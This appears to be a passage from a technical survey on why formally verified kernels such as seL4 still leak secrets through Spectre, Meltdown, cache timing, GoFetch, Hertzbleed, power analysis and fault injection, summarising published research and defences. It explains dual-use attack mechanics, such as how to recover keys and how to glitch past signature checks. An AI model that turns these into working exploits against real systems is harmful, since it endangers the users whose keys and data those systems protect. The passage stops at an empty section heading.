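This variant of Spectre doesn't need a bounds check in the victim's code. The attacker finds a gadget, a short sequence of the victim's existing instructions that reads a secret and then reads an address that depends on it. The attacker trains the branch predictor to send the victim to the gadget, which the processor then runs speculatively. In a test on Windows, the researchers found a usable two-instruction, nine-byte gadget in a standard system library. The victim only had to call `Sleep` while two of its registers held data from the attacker.

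In both variants of Spectre, the victim's own code reads data that the victim has permission to read. In Meltdown, the attacker's program reads kernel memory directly. When Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018) described the attack in *Meltdown*, operating systems normally included the whole kernel in every program's address space and marked its pages as accessible only in privileged mode. A program that tried to read them caused an exception, but the affected Intel processors fetched the data and let later instructions use it before raising the exception.

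The attacker's program reads a kernel byte, multiplies it by 4,096 and reads that position in its own array, all before the processor raises the exception. It then handles the exception and times its reads of the array to recover the byte. The kernel's address space usually included all of physical memory, so the attacker could read the data of every program on the machine, at up to 503 KB per second. Lipp and colleagues found the flaw in Intel processors dating back to 2010. Spectre was slower but affected AMD and Arm processors as well.

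Operating systems defended against Meltdown with a technique called KAISER, later known as kernel page-table isolation. Its designers had meant it to hide the kernel's location in memory from attackers. According to *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020), it essentially removes the kernel from each program's address space, so attackers using Meltdown have no kernel data to read. It does nothing against Spectre, because the victim's code must be able to read its own data.

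### Why a proof against the ISA misses these attacks

The ISA specifies the contents of registers and memory after each instruction. In the Spectre example, the victim rejects the bad value of `x` and leaves `y` unchanged, as the ISA requires. In Meltdown, the forbidden read raises an exception and the program never receives the byte. Lipp and colleagues conclude that "no security problem arises" at the architectural level.

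Noninterference proofs compare two runs that start out identical except for the secret. In the Spectre example, the secret might be 84 in one run and 85 in the other. When the victim's code finishes, the registers and all memory except the secret are the same in both runs. Only the cache differs, because the first run loaded `array2[21504]` and the second loaded `array2[21760]`. The attacker detects this difference by measuring time, which the ISA doesn't specify. Heiser (2018), in *Stop the Leaks!*, calls the ISA a purely functional contract, sufficient for proving functional correctness but insufficient for timing security.

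A hardware model has to include both a cache and speculation to reveal Spectre. If the model had a cache but ran instructions strictly in order, the second line of the example would never run with a bad `x`, and the modelled cache would contain no trace of the secret. Researchers have since written contracts that describe speculation, which a later section covers.

Kocher and colleagues list several protections that depend on the processor to "faithfully execute software, including its safety checks". They include sandboxes, separation between processes, and proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a machine-checkable proof that it is safe to run. Lipp and colleagues assumed the operating system had no bugs when they designed their attack, so proving the kernel's code correct would not have stopped it.

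### What happened to seL4 in 2018

Linux developers were preparing their version of KAISER before Meltdown became public. On 25 December 2017, a member of seL4's mailing list asked whether the problem affected seL4. People then understood the patch as protection for address randomisation, which loads a kernel at an unpredictable place in memory to make its bugs harder to exploit. Adrian Danis, an engineer on seL4, replied that seL4 didn't use randomisation because it didn't have those kinds of bugs. He added that nobody knew how to stop programs from probing the microarchitecture to learn about each other without making the system prohibitively slow.

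His answer about randomisation was reasonable, but Meltdown could read the kernel's memory, not just locate it. Soon after the disclosure, the seL4 developers reported in Trustworthy Systems' *Crisis* that Meltdown affected seL4 and that a user program could attack the kernel with Spectre, though they expected hardening the kernel to be easy. Their answer to whether one user program could attack another on seL4 was "an unequivocal yes".

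The kernel's developers responded to Meltdown with a patch similar to KAISER, called the SKIM window (short for "Static Kernel Image with Microstate"). While a user program runs, its address space contains only the kernel's fixed image and a small amount of state, instead of everything the kernel can reach. The developers regarded this as a complete defence against Meltdown and expected it to have little effect on the formal model. The first version was for 64-bit Intel processors, with a 32-bit version to follow.

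The patch slowed the kernel. The developers had no final figures, but they called the slowdown "non-negligible" and expected it to be greater than for a large kernel such as Linux. Programs on a microkernel communicate by passing messages through the kernel, so a microkernel switches between address spaces more often, and the patch adds more switches.

Spectre was harder to fix because part of the problem was in users' programs. Only the programmers who wrote them could add barriers against the bounds-check variant. For the indirect-branch variant, the developers planned a system call that would let a program ask the kernel to flush the branch predictor whenever it switched to that program. The flush was slow on x86, so they made it optional. Programs could also use retpoline, a faster technique from Google that suppresses prediction only for indirect jumps.

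The kernel may have had some accidental protection against the indirect-branch variant. Its developers wrote it in a restricted subset of C that their proof tools could handle, and they used no function pointers. Calls through function pointers compile to indirect branches, so an attacker had fewer branches to redirect. The developers said only that this protection was possible and that they were still investigating. Their caution was justified, because compilers can also produce indirect jumps from `switch` statements, and Kocher and colleagues warned that attackers might mistrain return instructions.

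Muen's developers did a similar check of their small separation kernel, which is designed to keep the programs on one machine isolated from one another. *Impact of Spectre* (Rueegsegger, 2018) reported that Muen was also affected. The developers found one indirect jump, present only in the debug version, and one place where the kernel used an index after a range check.

Neither attack contradicted a theorem about seL4. Meltdown affected seL4 on Intel's x86 processors, where functional correctness is still the only proof the project lists. That proof was not complete in January 2018, but Meltdown would not have contradicted it even if it had been, because the attack changes nothing that functional correctness describes.

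A Spectre attack could have leaked data from a system with a confidentiality proof. seL4 had a confidentiality theorem for 32-bit Arm that applied to the Sabre Lite board, which has an ARMv7 processor, and the developers were adding predictor flushes for ARMv7 at the time. The theorem would still have been true after such a leak, because it doesn't cover timing channels.

Heiser's measurements from July 2018 show that the leaks were hard to close. His group used every flush operation that the manufacturers documented and tested whether one program could still affect another's speed. At least one channel remained on each of the five processors, including the Cortex-A9 in the Sabre Lite. Intel's first microcode patch for Spectre, which it later withdrew, closed the branch-history channel on a Haswell processor but left one open on a newer Skylake.

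Two years later, a mailing-list user asked about seL4's defences against these flaws. Gernot Heiser (2020) replied that the Meltdown defence had been in place on x86 since the announcement, and that "verification has to assume sane behaviour of the hardware". He wrote that his team could only add workarounds after manufacturers sold broken hardware. The team's longer-term aim was time protection, which would remove timing channels in general instead of countering published attacks one by one.

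### Later attacks and the fixes they got past

Processor makers responded to Spectre's indirect-branch variant by separating the predictions of different programs. Intel's eIBRS stops user programs from influencing the kernel's predictions, and the IBPB barrier instruction clears old predictions when the processor switches between programs. Researchers call this approach domain isolation, where a domain is a program, a virtual machine or the kernel. The table lists attacks from 2025 and 2026 that bypassed it or related defences.

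| Attack | Published | Defences it got past | Highest reported leak rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch Privilege Injection | May 2025 | Intel's eIBRS and IBPB | 5.6 KiB/s |
| Training Solo | May 2025 | Domain isolation, including eIBRS and IBPB | 17 KB/s from the kernel, 8.5 KB/s from a hypervisor |
| VMScape | September 2025 | Isolation between virtual machines and programs on the host | 32 B/s |
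| TONTOU | August 2026 | AMD's Safe RET and, in part, Intel's eIBRS | About 5 B/s |
| Branch Target Reuse | September 2026 | Linux's protections for code generated in the kernel | 5.7 KB/s or 8 B/s (reports differ) |

The processor labels each prediction with the privilege level it belongs to, but it updates the predictor slightly after the instructions that cause the updates. Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi (2025) showed in *Branch Privilege Injection* that a user program can switch into the kernel during this delay, so that its own prediction receives the kernel's label. Their exploit read arbitrary memory from fully updated Linux systems on six generations of Intel processors. Intel's hardware defences had lasted almost six years, according to the ETH Zurich team's statement in GamingOnLinux's *More Intel CPU security flaws revealed with Branch Privilege Injection* (2025). HotHardware's *Intel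 CPUs Face Renewed Data Leak Threat As Spectre Mitigations Fall Short* reports that Intel's microcode fix slowed processors by up to 2.7 per cent.

Domain isolation also assumes that attackers have to train the predictor with their own code. *Training Solo*, a paper from the VUSec group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, showed that attackers can make the kernel train it instead. One exploit used small filter programs that Linux lets any user load into the kernel, and it leaked 1.7 KB per second even on Intel's latest generation. The researchers also found that on some Intel processors, direct branches, which always go to the same place, could train the predictions for indirect ones. This flaw allowed another exploit to leak 17 KB per second, and it broke isolation between user programs and between virtual machines. Intel released a new instruction and microcode updates, and kernel developers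 moved indirect branches to positions in memory where the flaw doesn't apply.

VMScape attacks the boundary between a virtual machine and the computer that hosts it. A malicious virtual machine on an AMD Zen 4 processor read memory from an unmodified copy of QEMU, the host program that emulates its devices, and recovered disk-encryption keys (Graf, Rüegge, Hajiabadi and Razavi, abstract reproduced in Semiconductor Engineering, 2025). The attack leaks 32 bytes per second, so a 32-byte key takes about a second to read once the attacker has located it. The researchers proposed selectively flushing the branch predictor, with little overhead in common cases. Intel (2025) wrote in its *VMSCAPE* notice that existing mitigations could deal with the problem on its processors.

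TONTOU, an attack by Trujillo and Yan at MIT, targets the gap between cleaning the predictor and using it. Intel's processors clean the predictor on entry to the kernel, while AMD's Safe RET cleans it just before each return instruction. Both designs are safe only if nothing hostile can happen in the gap, as Clubic's *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET* explains. The researchers scheduled rapid timer interrupts until one landed in the gap, which is only two instructions wide on AMD. The kernel's own handling of that interrupt then put harmful predictions back.

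The full exploit ran on an AMD Zen 2 processor and read memory with about 92 per cent accuracy. It found the file of password hashes in five of ten attempts, at an average of 18 minutes each. The researchers also caused mispredictions on Intel processors, but an attack on them requires particular software conditions. According to Digital Trends' *MIT researchers found a new Spectre attack*, AMD released a kernel patch, but Intel planned no further fix because it considered real-world exploitation too dependent on circumstances.

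The newest of these attacks is Branch Target Reuse, which Kovacs (2026) reported on 29 September in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*. Browsers and the Linux kernel generate machine code while they run, delete it, and put new code in the same memory. The predictor may still hold destinations from the deleted code. When the new code runs, the processor can jump speculatively to an old destination, which may now be in the middle of an instruction. Starting there, the processor reads the same bytes as different instructions, and an attacker can arrange for them to form a gadget. Linux disguises the constants in generated code to stop attackers from planting instructions in this way, but the researchers bypassed that defense.

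Reports of the BTR attack's speed differ widely. TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns hitting JIT engines via side channel attacks* gives an expected 5.7 KB per second on one Intel design and 5.4 KB on another, while Linuxiac's *New Spectre-v2 BTR Attack Can Leak Linux Kernel Memory* gives about 8 bytes per second. Both articles report that the attack recovered the administrator's password hash. Linux now flushes the predictor when the kernel reuses memory for generated code.

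Some of these attacks would be difficult to carry over to seL4, though nobody appears to have tried. The filter-program exploit in Training Solo and the Linux version of Branch Target Reuse both need a kernel that runs code supplied by ordinary users, which seL4 doesn't do. But flaws that let one user program influence another's predictions are in the processor, so they matter for any system that relies on IBPB to separate programs, whatever its kernel.

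RISC-V is especially relevant because seL4's 64-bit RISC-V version has one of the project's most complete sets of proofs. According to SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026), researchers at CISPA and KU Leuven found all the major Spectre variants on three commercial RISC-V processors that run instructions out of order, the SiFive P550 and T-Head's Xuantie C910 and C920. On the C910, they read Linux kernel memory at 338 bytes per second. Software defences written for x86 and Arm do not transfer directly to RISC-V. The RISC-V instruction set is the same whether or not a processor speculates, so seL4's hardware model does not distinguish these chips from simpler ones that do not leak in this way.

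## How do timing and power betray code proved free of leaks?

Spectre makes a processor run instructions that the program would have skipped. Timing and power attacks work even when the processor runs only the correct instructions, because the time and power those instructions use can depend on the data. Paul Kocher published the first timing attack on cryptography in 1996. Cryptographers responded with constant-time code, in which branches, memory addresses and the inputs to variable-time instructions do not depend on secrets. Verifiers have since proved that some cryptographic libraries meet this standard. Researchers have still recovered keys from constant-time code by using effects that the standard doesn't cover.

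### How a shared cache reveals a secret

Flush+Reload, the cache attack used in the Spectre example, works only if the attacker and the victim share memory. Daniel Gruss's thesis *Software-based Microarchitectural Attacks* (2017) also describes Prime+Probe, which needs no shared memory. A processor can keep a given block of memory in only a few lines of the cache, called a set, and the block's address determines which set. The attacker fills a set with its own data, lets the victim run, and measures how long the data takes to read again. A slow read means the victim used the same set and pushed some of the attacker's data out.

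Suppose a cipher has a table of 256 four-byte entries and reads the entry at position p XOR k, as older implementations of AES did. Here p is a byte of the message, k is a byte of the key, and XOR compares two numbers bit by bit, giving 1 where the bits differ. A 64-byte cache line holds 16 entries, so an attacker who finds out which line the victim read learns the top four bits of p XOR k. If p is 3A in hexadecimal and the victim read line 9, the top four bits of k are 3 XOR 9, which is A, and the attacker has half of that key byte.

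### The channels measured on seL4

seL4's confidentiality theorem leaves out time, so Cock, Ge and colleagues (2014) measured the kernel's timing channels for *The Last Mile*. The group, which included members of the seL4 team, collected about 2,000 hours of observations on six processors released between 2005 and 2012.

Researchers ran two programs in turn on one core and gave them separate memory. The sender wrote to its own memory to push a chosen number of the receiver's cache lines out of the cache. The receiver worked through an array as large as the biggest cache and counted how many lines it reached in one time slice. The receiver used the kernel's scheduler as a clock, with a helper thread recording how far the count had advanced each time the kernel switched threads.

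The researchers then estimated P(o | i), the probability that the receiver counts o lines when the sender evicts i lines. The Shannon capacity C is the largest average number of bits that one observation can convey:

C = max over p of Σ p(i) P(o | i) log₂ [P(o | i) / P(o)]

The sum runs over every i and o. p(i) is how often the sender chooses i, and P(o) is the resulting overall probability of o. If the count does not depend on the sender, P(o | i) equals P(o), so every logarithm is zero and the capacity is zero. On Samsung's Exynos4412, the capacity was about 7 bits. Each observation took three 1-millisecond slices, so the receiver made 333 observations per second and the channel carried about 2,300 bits per second.

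Cock and colleagues tested two countermeasures. In cache colouring, the kernel gives each program memory that maps to different cache sets, so the programs can't evict each other's data. Colouring can't divide the small first-level caches, so the kernel flushes them at every switch. In instruction-based scheduling, the kernel ends a time slice after a fixed number of instructions instead of a fixed time. The receiver should then reach the same number of cache lines however slow its memory is, but this works only if the receiver has no other clock. The table gives the channel's bandwidth in bits per second.

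| Processor | Released | No countermeasure | Instruction-based scheduling | Cache colouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freescale i.MX31 | 2005 | 1,400 | 0.1 | 7.1 |
| Intel E6550 (2 ms slices) | 2007 | 1,500 | 9.5 | 76 |
| TI DM3730 | 2010 | 1,800 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| TI AM3358 | 2011 | 1,600 | 0.6 | 5.0 |
| Freescale i.MX6 | 2011 | 2,100 | Not tested | 12 |
| Samsung Exynos4412 | 2012 | 2,400 | 400 | 27 |

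Instruction-based scheduling closed the channel on the oldest chip, as far as the measurements could show, but worked poorly on the newest. The Exynos seems to delay the interrupt that ends a slice until the instruction stream pauses, for example on a cache miss. The interrupt arrived about 120 cycles late when the sender left the cache alone and about 40 cycles late when it evicted a lot of data, so the length of the slice revealed what the sender had done.

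Every channel that remained after colouring was larger than sampling error would plausibly produce. On the Exynos, part of the leak came from the TLB, and flushing it reduced the bandwidth from 27 to 25 bits per second. The researchers did not find the source of the rest. At 25 bits per second, a program could in theory leak a 1,024-bit key in about 41 seconds. The i.MX6 is the processor on the Sabre Lite board, where seL4 has its oldest confidentiality proof.

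The sender in these tests leaked information on purpose, so an honest program that leaks by accident would probably reveal less. But the seL4 confidentiality proof assumes that all software outside the kernel is malicious, so a deliberate sender is a fair test.

The measurements also revealed a previously unreported channel. On the AM3358, the counter that programs use to measure clock cycles appeared to miss a cycle whenever the processor mispredicted a branch, so one program could pass information to another by influencing its reading, at up to 1,100 bits per second. The kernel can close this channel by giving each program its own virtual counter. In Heiser's 2018 tests on the Cortex-A9, the core in the i.MX6, flushing still left the channel through the first-level instruction cache with a quarter of its original capacity.

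### What a constant-time proof covers

Cock and colleagues also tested Lucky Thirteen, a network attack on the encryption protocol TLS and its variant DTLS. The attacker intercepts encrypted packets, alters them and sends them to the server, which takes slightly longer to reject some than others, depending on their contents. Against an old version of the OpenSSL library, an attacker on a neighbouring machine could tell two packets apart almost every time from a single timing. An attacker in Oregon, 12,000 km from the server in Sydney, was right about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

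OpenSSL's developers had already released a "constant-time" fix, but on the researchers' Arm board the neighbouring attacker could still tell the packets apart 62 per cent of the time. The researchers cut this to 57 per cent by having seL4 hold every reply until a fixed time, without changing the vulnerable code. Their method added 1.7 per cent to the processor's load, compared with 10 per cent for OpenSSL's fix, but a server with no other work could handle only about half as many packets.

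OpenSSL's fix came without a proof. A proof of constant-time code compares two runs of a program that start with the same public data and different secrets:

public(s) = public(t) ⇒ trace(s) = trace(t)

Here s and t are the starting states, and public(s) is the part of s that the attacker may know. trace(s) lists the direction of every branch and the address of every memory access in the run from s. Stricter versions also list the inputs to instructions such as division, whose speed can depend on those inputs. The property is a form of noninterference in which the attacker observes the trace.

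Programmers achieve it by replacing decisions with arithmetic. Many algorithms need to swap two values if a secret bit is 1. An `if` statement would reveal the bit through the branch, so cryptographers write this instead:

```c
mask = 0 - bit;
t = mask & (a ^ b);
a = a ^ t;
b = b ^ t;
```

If `bit` is 1, `mask` is all ones, `t` is `a ^ b`, and the last two lines swap the values. If `bit` is 0, `t` is zero and the values stay the same. The processor runs the same four lines in both cases.

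Three well-known projects verify cryptographic code of this kind. HACL\*, a library that supplies code to Firefox, is generated from programs written in F\*, a proof-oriented language. It gives secret numbers a special type that doesn't allow branching on them or using them as array positions, so F\* rejects any program that does either. Fiat-Crypto generates the arithmetic for elliptic-curve cryptography, including code that Chrome uses. Its main theorem is functional correctness, and the constant-time property follows from the form of the code, which has no branches or secret-dependent lookups. Jasmin is a language close to assembly for writing fast cryptographic code, and it has a tool that checks the trace.

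A compiler can undo this work by turning the masked swap back into a branch. HACL\* code usually runs this risk because it goes through an ordinary C compiler. Jasmin's compiler has a proof that it preserves the constant-time property down to assembly.

None of these theorems models time, so they support a claim about timing only if running the same instructions at the same addresses always takes the same time and has the same effect on the cache. Two attacks, GoFetch and Hertzbleed, showed that this is false on widely sold processors. Both targeted code written to the same standard as the three verified projects, though not code from the projects themselves.

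### A prefetcher that treats data as addresses

Prefetchers load data into the cache before a program uses it. Most predict the next address from recently used addresses, which constant-time code keeps independent of secrets. Apple's M-series processors also have a data memory-dependent prefetcher (DMP), which examines the data itself. If a value arriving in the cache looks like an address, the DMP may fetch the data at that address.

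An earlier paper, *Augury*, described this prefetcher as activating only when a program stepped through an array of addresses and followed each one, which constant-time code rarely does. *GoFetch* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that one ordinary load was enough, and that the prefetcher followed every address in the cache line that the load brought in.

To see how this leaks a secret, suppose a program stores y = s XOR x in memory, where s is secret and x comes from the attacker. The attacker picks an address a and a guess g, and sends x = g XOR a:

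y = s XOR g XOR a, which equals a only if g = s

If the guess is right, the DMP fetches the data at address a, and the attacker detects the fetch with Prime+Probe. The program itself accesses the same addresses whatever s is, so it satisfies the constant-time definition. Chen and colleagues used the same principle to break a standard constant-time swap.

Attackers of real cryptography choose inputs so that each guess concerns only a small part of the key. An RSA key depends on two secret primes, p and q, and Go's library begins decryption by computing the remainder when the ciphertext c is divided by p. If c is smaller than p, the remainder is c itself. The attacker puts addresses in the lowest part of c, so the DMP activates only if c is smaller than p.

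This lets the attacker find p one bit at a time. Suppose they know that p begins with 110. They send a c that begins with 1101 and is otherwise zero except in its lowest part. If the DMP activates, c is smaller than p and the next bit of p is 1. Otherwise the next bit is 0. Once they have 560 of the 1,024 bits, they can compute the rest with a known mathematical method.

The researchers recovered keys from four implementations on an Apple M1. Kyber and Dilithium are designed to resist quantum computers, and the US standards agency NIST had selected both.

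| Target | Implementation | Time on the victim's machine | Computation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 | Go | 49 minutes | Almost none |
| Diffie-Hellman (2048-bit) | OpenSSL | 2.3 hours | Almost none |
| Kyber-512 | Reference code | 59 minutes | 4.8 hours |
| Dilithium-2 | Cloudflare's CIRCL | 9.9 hours | 4.6 hours |

The Dilithium figure leaves out an earlier stage in which the attacker requested 4 billion signatures. In every case, the attacker had to run an ordinary program on the same machine as the victim and get the victim to process inputs the attacker chose. The two programs did not have to share memory.

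The Kyber attack would probably work on verified code too. Kyber decrypts a message before checking that the ciphertext is genuine, and it hides the result if the check fails. By then the decrypted message is already in memory, where it can activate the DMP. Chen and colleagues consider this fundamental to the method that protects Kyber from malicious ciphertexts, so a verified implementation that follows the same steps would also store the message.

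The researchers told Apple about the attack on 5 December 2023, 107 days before publishing it, and Apple was still investigating when they wrote the paper. OpenSSL's developers replied that attacks from the same machine were outside their threat model, and the Go team rated the problem low severity. Kyber and Dilithium's designers agreed that cryptographic code could run on Apple's slower efficiency cores, where the DMP doesn't activate, until manufacturers fixed the hardware.

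Software can turn off the DMP on the M3 by setting a documented processor bit, but this doesn't work on the M1 or M2. According to the researchers' website, *GoFetch*, the developer Hector Martin found another bit in April 2024 that turns it off on those chips, though macOS did not support setting it at the time.

Intel's 13th-generation processors also have a DMP, but it was too selective for the original attack. In December 2024, the team announced a follow-up, *Peek-a-Walk*, which reverse-engineered Intel's DMP and leaked information even when the DMP tried to follow invalid addresses. Chen and colleagues want manufacturers to include DMPs in the contract between hardware and software, or at least to let programs switch them off.

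### Finding a key by averaging power measurements

The values a processor handles also affect how much power it uses. Engineers commonly approximate this effect with the Hamming weight, the number of 1 bits in a value, or the Hamming distance, the number of bits that change from one value to the next. Kocher first publicly discussed attacks based on power use in 1998.

In a made-up example, a smart card combines each message byte p with a secret key byte k by computing v = p XOR k. The card uses 1 extra milliwatt for each 1 bit in v, and unrelated activity adds random noise with a standard deviation of 20 milliwatts. The attacker knows p, which varies at random, and records the card's power use during each computation. Researchers call each recording a trace.

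To find the lowest bit of k, the attacker sorts the traces by the lowest bit of p and averages each group. The other seven bits of v are 1 half the time, so they add an average of 3.5 milliwatts to both groups. The lowest bit of v adds 1 milliwatt to only one group, and the key determines which:

| Lowest bit of k | Average extra power when p ends in 0 | Average extra power when p ends in 1 | Difference |
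|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 mW | 4.5 mW | +1 mW |
| 1 | 4.5 mW | 3.5 mW | −1 mW |

One trace is useless, because the noise is 20 times as large as the difference. Averaging reduces the noise. With n traces in each group, the standard error of the difference is about:

20 × √(2 / n) milliwatts

With 100 traces per group, the error is 2.8 milliwatts, still too large to show the difference. With 20,000, it is 0.2 milliwatts, and the sign of the difference is clear. The attacker can then sort the same 40,000 traces by each remaining bit of p in turn. Recovering a 128-bit key this way takes 128 easy decisions instead of a search through 2¹²⁸ possible keys.

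The attacker doesn't need to know when the card handles the byte, because they compare the two averages at every point in the recording. A difference appears only where the power consumption depends on that bit.

Constant-time code doesn't protect against this. The card runs the same instructions at the same addresses for every key, but the trace in a constant-time proof doesn't include the values they work on.

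The early attacks required physical access to attach probes to devices such as smart cards. Many processors now let software read their power use, and attackers have used those readings to recover keys without touching the machine. Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hertzbleed* that restricting access to the readings blocks such attacks, but their own attack doesn't need the readings.

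### When power use changes the clock speed

Modern Intel and AMD processors adjust their own clock speed. Under a heavy load they run fast until they reach a power or temperature limit, then slow down enough to stay within it. A computation that uses more power can therefore take longer.

Wang and colleagues repeated the same shift instructions on an Intel i7-9700, using a register that contained 16, 32 or 48 ones. The processor alternated between 4.3 and 4.4 GHz, and it spent more time at the lower speed when the register contained more ones. Hamming weight and Hamming distance both had an effect, and the effects were additive. Constant-time programming aims to keep the number of clock cycles the same, but here the length of each cycle depended on the data.

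The differences are tiny and build up over milliseconds, so an attack has to make the victim repeat a data-dependent operation many times. The researchers did this to a server running SIKE, a method for agreeing on encryption keys that was then a candidate in NIST's post-quantum competition. The server used a fixed 378-bit secret key.

The attacker recovers the key one bit at a time, starting from the lowest. For each new bit, they construct a ciphertext from the bits they already know. If the new bit differs from the one before it, decryption produces a zero at that point and almost every later value is also zero, so the processor uses less power and runs faster. If the two bits are the same, the calculation continues with ordinary values.

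The researchers sent 300 copies of a ciphertext at once to a server running Cloudflare's CIRCL library, timed the last reply, and repeated this 400 times for each bit. They interpreted a typical time of 660.2 milliseconds or less as zeros, and 662.5 milliseconds or more as ordinary values. The attack on Microsoft's PQCrypto-SIDH library needed 1,000 copies at a time. The attacks recovered the full key in 36 hours from CIRCL and 89 hours from Microsoft's library. The researchers found the last 14 bits by trying every possibility.

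The attacker only had to send requests from another machine on the same network and time the replies, without running code on the server or measuring its power. SIKE, like Kyber, rejects malformed ciphertexts only after the secret computation, when the timing has already revealed the bit. Wang and colleagues wrote that they did not claim to invalidate SIKE's security proof.

The Hertzbleed researchers told Intel, Cloudflare and Microsoft about the attack in the third quarter of 2021, AMD in early 2022, and the public on 14 June 2022. Cloudflare and Microsoft made their libraries check ciphertexts before decrypting them, which slowed decryption by 5 and 11 per cent respectively. According to the researchers' website, *Hertzbleed Attack*, neither Intel nor AMD planned a microcode patch, and Intel instead published guidance for cryptographic programmers.

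Turning off frequency boost prevented the leak in the researchers' tests but greatly reduced speed. Intel, however, told BleepingComputer that the leak can occur whether or not the feature is on (*New Hertzbleed side channel attack affects Intel AMD CPUs*).

Mathematicians soon broke SIKE by an unrelated method, and it is no longer in use. But in 2023 the Hertzbleed team extended its attack to constant-time implementations of other schemes, including the widely used signature algorithm ECDSA. The team also used it to steal pixels from other websites in Chrome.

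Programs can also use the clock speed to communicate deliberately. On the i7-9700, Wang and colleagues sent data between two programs at 30 bits per second, slightly more than the channel left on the Exynos after cache colouring. Colouring and flushing caches would not close this channel, because the clock speed depends on the processor's power use, not on the contents of its caches.

To remove the leak at its source, programmers would have to make power use independent of secrets. Wang and colleagues suggest masking, which splits a secret into random shares so that no single share reveals it, but they note that masked code has also leaked through power in practice.

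## What happens when an attacker makes the hardware miscompute?

GoFetch and Hertzbleed leave the processor's results correct. In fault injection, an attacker makes the hardware compute or store a wrong value, then uses the error to get past a security check or work out a secret key. Attackers can cause these errors by disturbing a chip's clock or power supply, by aiming electromagnetic pulses or laser light at it, and on some machines by running a program. Rowhammer is a fault attack on memory, but the attacks below can also corrupt instructions and arithmetic inside the processor, so a correct program with correct inputs can produce a wrong answer.

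### How a chip comes to store a wrong value

A processor holds its working bits in components called flip-flops. Signals travel from one flip-flop to the next through logic circuits that do the calculating, and at each tick of the clock the receiving flip-flop stores whatever has reached it. The ticks have to be far enough apart for the slowest signal to arrive. Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo (2017), in *CLKscrew*, give the condition as:

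T_clk ≥ T_FF + T_max_path + T_setup + K

T_clk is the time between clock ticks. A flip-flop needs a steady input for T_setup just before a tick and for T_FF just after it. T_max_path is the time a signal takes to travel the slowest path through the logic, and K is a constant for the chip. If a signal arrives too late, the flip-flop keeps its old value, which the next stage of the calculation then uses.

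Speeding up the clock shortens T_clk, the time between ticks, and lowering the voltage slows the logic, which lengthens T_max_path. Tang and colleagues raised one core of a phone's processor from 2.61 to 3.69 GHz, which cut T_clk from 383 to 271 picoseconds.

*Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (Yuce, Schaumont and Witteman, 2018) reviews the main techniques. A clock glitch shortens one clock cycle, and a voltage glitch briefly lowers the supply voltage. With both, the attacker can choose when the fault happens but has little control over where, because the glitch affects the whole chip. An electromagnetic pulse from a small coil held above the chip induces currents in the circuits beneath it. A laser can hit a single transistor, but the attacker has to open the chip's packaging first and may damage the chip permanently. The table uses the review's ratings.

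| Technique | Precision in space | Precision in time | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock glitch | Low | High | Low |
| Voltage glitch | Low | High | Low |
| Electromagnetic pulse | Medium (millimetres) | High (nanoseconds) | Low to high |
| Laser pulse | High (micrometres) | High (nanoseconds) | High |
| Power-management controls, from software | Low | Medium | None |
| Rowhammer | High | Medium | None |

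Some of the cheap equipment is very cheap. Researchers have caused faults in small processors with a gas lighter and with a camera flash.

### Skipping a security check

Many devices check a signature before they install new software:

```c
if (signature_is_valid(update))
    install(update);
```

A compiler turns the `if` into a comparison, which sets a flag in the processor, and a conditional branch, which reads the flag and jumps past the installation if the check failed. Yuce and colleagues analyzed how a single wrong bit could affect these instructions on a simple example processor. A wrong bit in the comparison can set the flag incorrectly. If the bit is wrong while the processor executes the branch, the branch can go the other way. If it is wrong while the processor fetches or decodes the branch, the processor may run a different instruction. Any of these can lead the device to install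 an update it should have rejected.

The attacker needs only one fault at the right moment to install an update without forging a signature, and if they can restart the device they can keep trying. A proof about this code would show that the device never installs an update with an invalid signature, but it would not cover a run in which the check fails and the installation happens anyway, because the ISA doesn't allow such a run.

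### One wrong signature reveals an RSA key

Faults can also reveal secrets. The classic example is an attack on RSA, whose public key consists of a number n and an exponent e. The number n is the product of two secret primes, p and q, and anyone who finds them can work out the private exponent d.

Take n = 55, which is 5 × 11, with e = 3 and d = 27. Real keys use an n with hundreds of digits. To sign the message 2, the signer computes:

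2²⁷ mod 55 = 18

Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power e. 18³ is 5,832, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 55, and 2 is the message.

Most implementations use a shortcut based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which makes signing about four times as fast. They do the calculation separately for each prime and then combine the results:

1. Modulo 5, the answer is 3.
2. Modulo 11, the answer is 7.
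3. The only number from 0 to 54 that leaves 3 when divided by 5 and 7 when divided by 11 is 18.

Suppose a fault makes the processor get 8 instead of 7 in step 2. In step 3, the processor then looks for a number that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 and 8 when divided by 11, and finds 8. The device sends out 8 as its signature.

An attacker who knows the message and the public key computes:

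8³ − 2 = 510

gcd(510, 55) = 5

The greatest common divisor of 510 and 55 is 5, one of the secret primes, and dividing 55 by it gives the other, 11. This works because the calculation for 5 was right, so 510 is still a multiple of 5, while the calculation for 11 was wrong, so 510 is not a multiple of 11. With a correct signature, the number would be a multiple of both primes, and the greatest common divisor would be 55, which the attacker already knows. Computing a greatest common divisor is fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits, but factoring n directly is not.

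In the 1990s, Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton showed in *On the importance of checking cryptographic protocols for faults* that one erroneous signature is enough to break RSA when the signer uses the Chinese remainder theorem as a shortcut. Other schemes require more faults. In the expanded version of the paper, they estimated that exposing a key in Schnorr's identification protocol takes around 10,000 faulty runs.

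The signing program in the example has no bugs. A verifier could prove that it always returns 18 for the message 2 and that it runs in constant time. The key leaked through the program's official output, a signature that anyone may see.

The signer can defend against this by checking each signature before releasing it. Here 8³ leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 55, not 2, so the device would detect the fault and send nothing. But in a model where the hardware never fails, the check always succeeds, so a compiler that could work this out would be allowed to delete it, and an ordinary correctness proof works equally well without it. Proving that the check is useful requires a model that includes faults, as in *A Formal Proof of Countermeasures Against Fault Injection Attacks on CRT-RSA* (2014).

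### Faults caused by software

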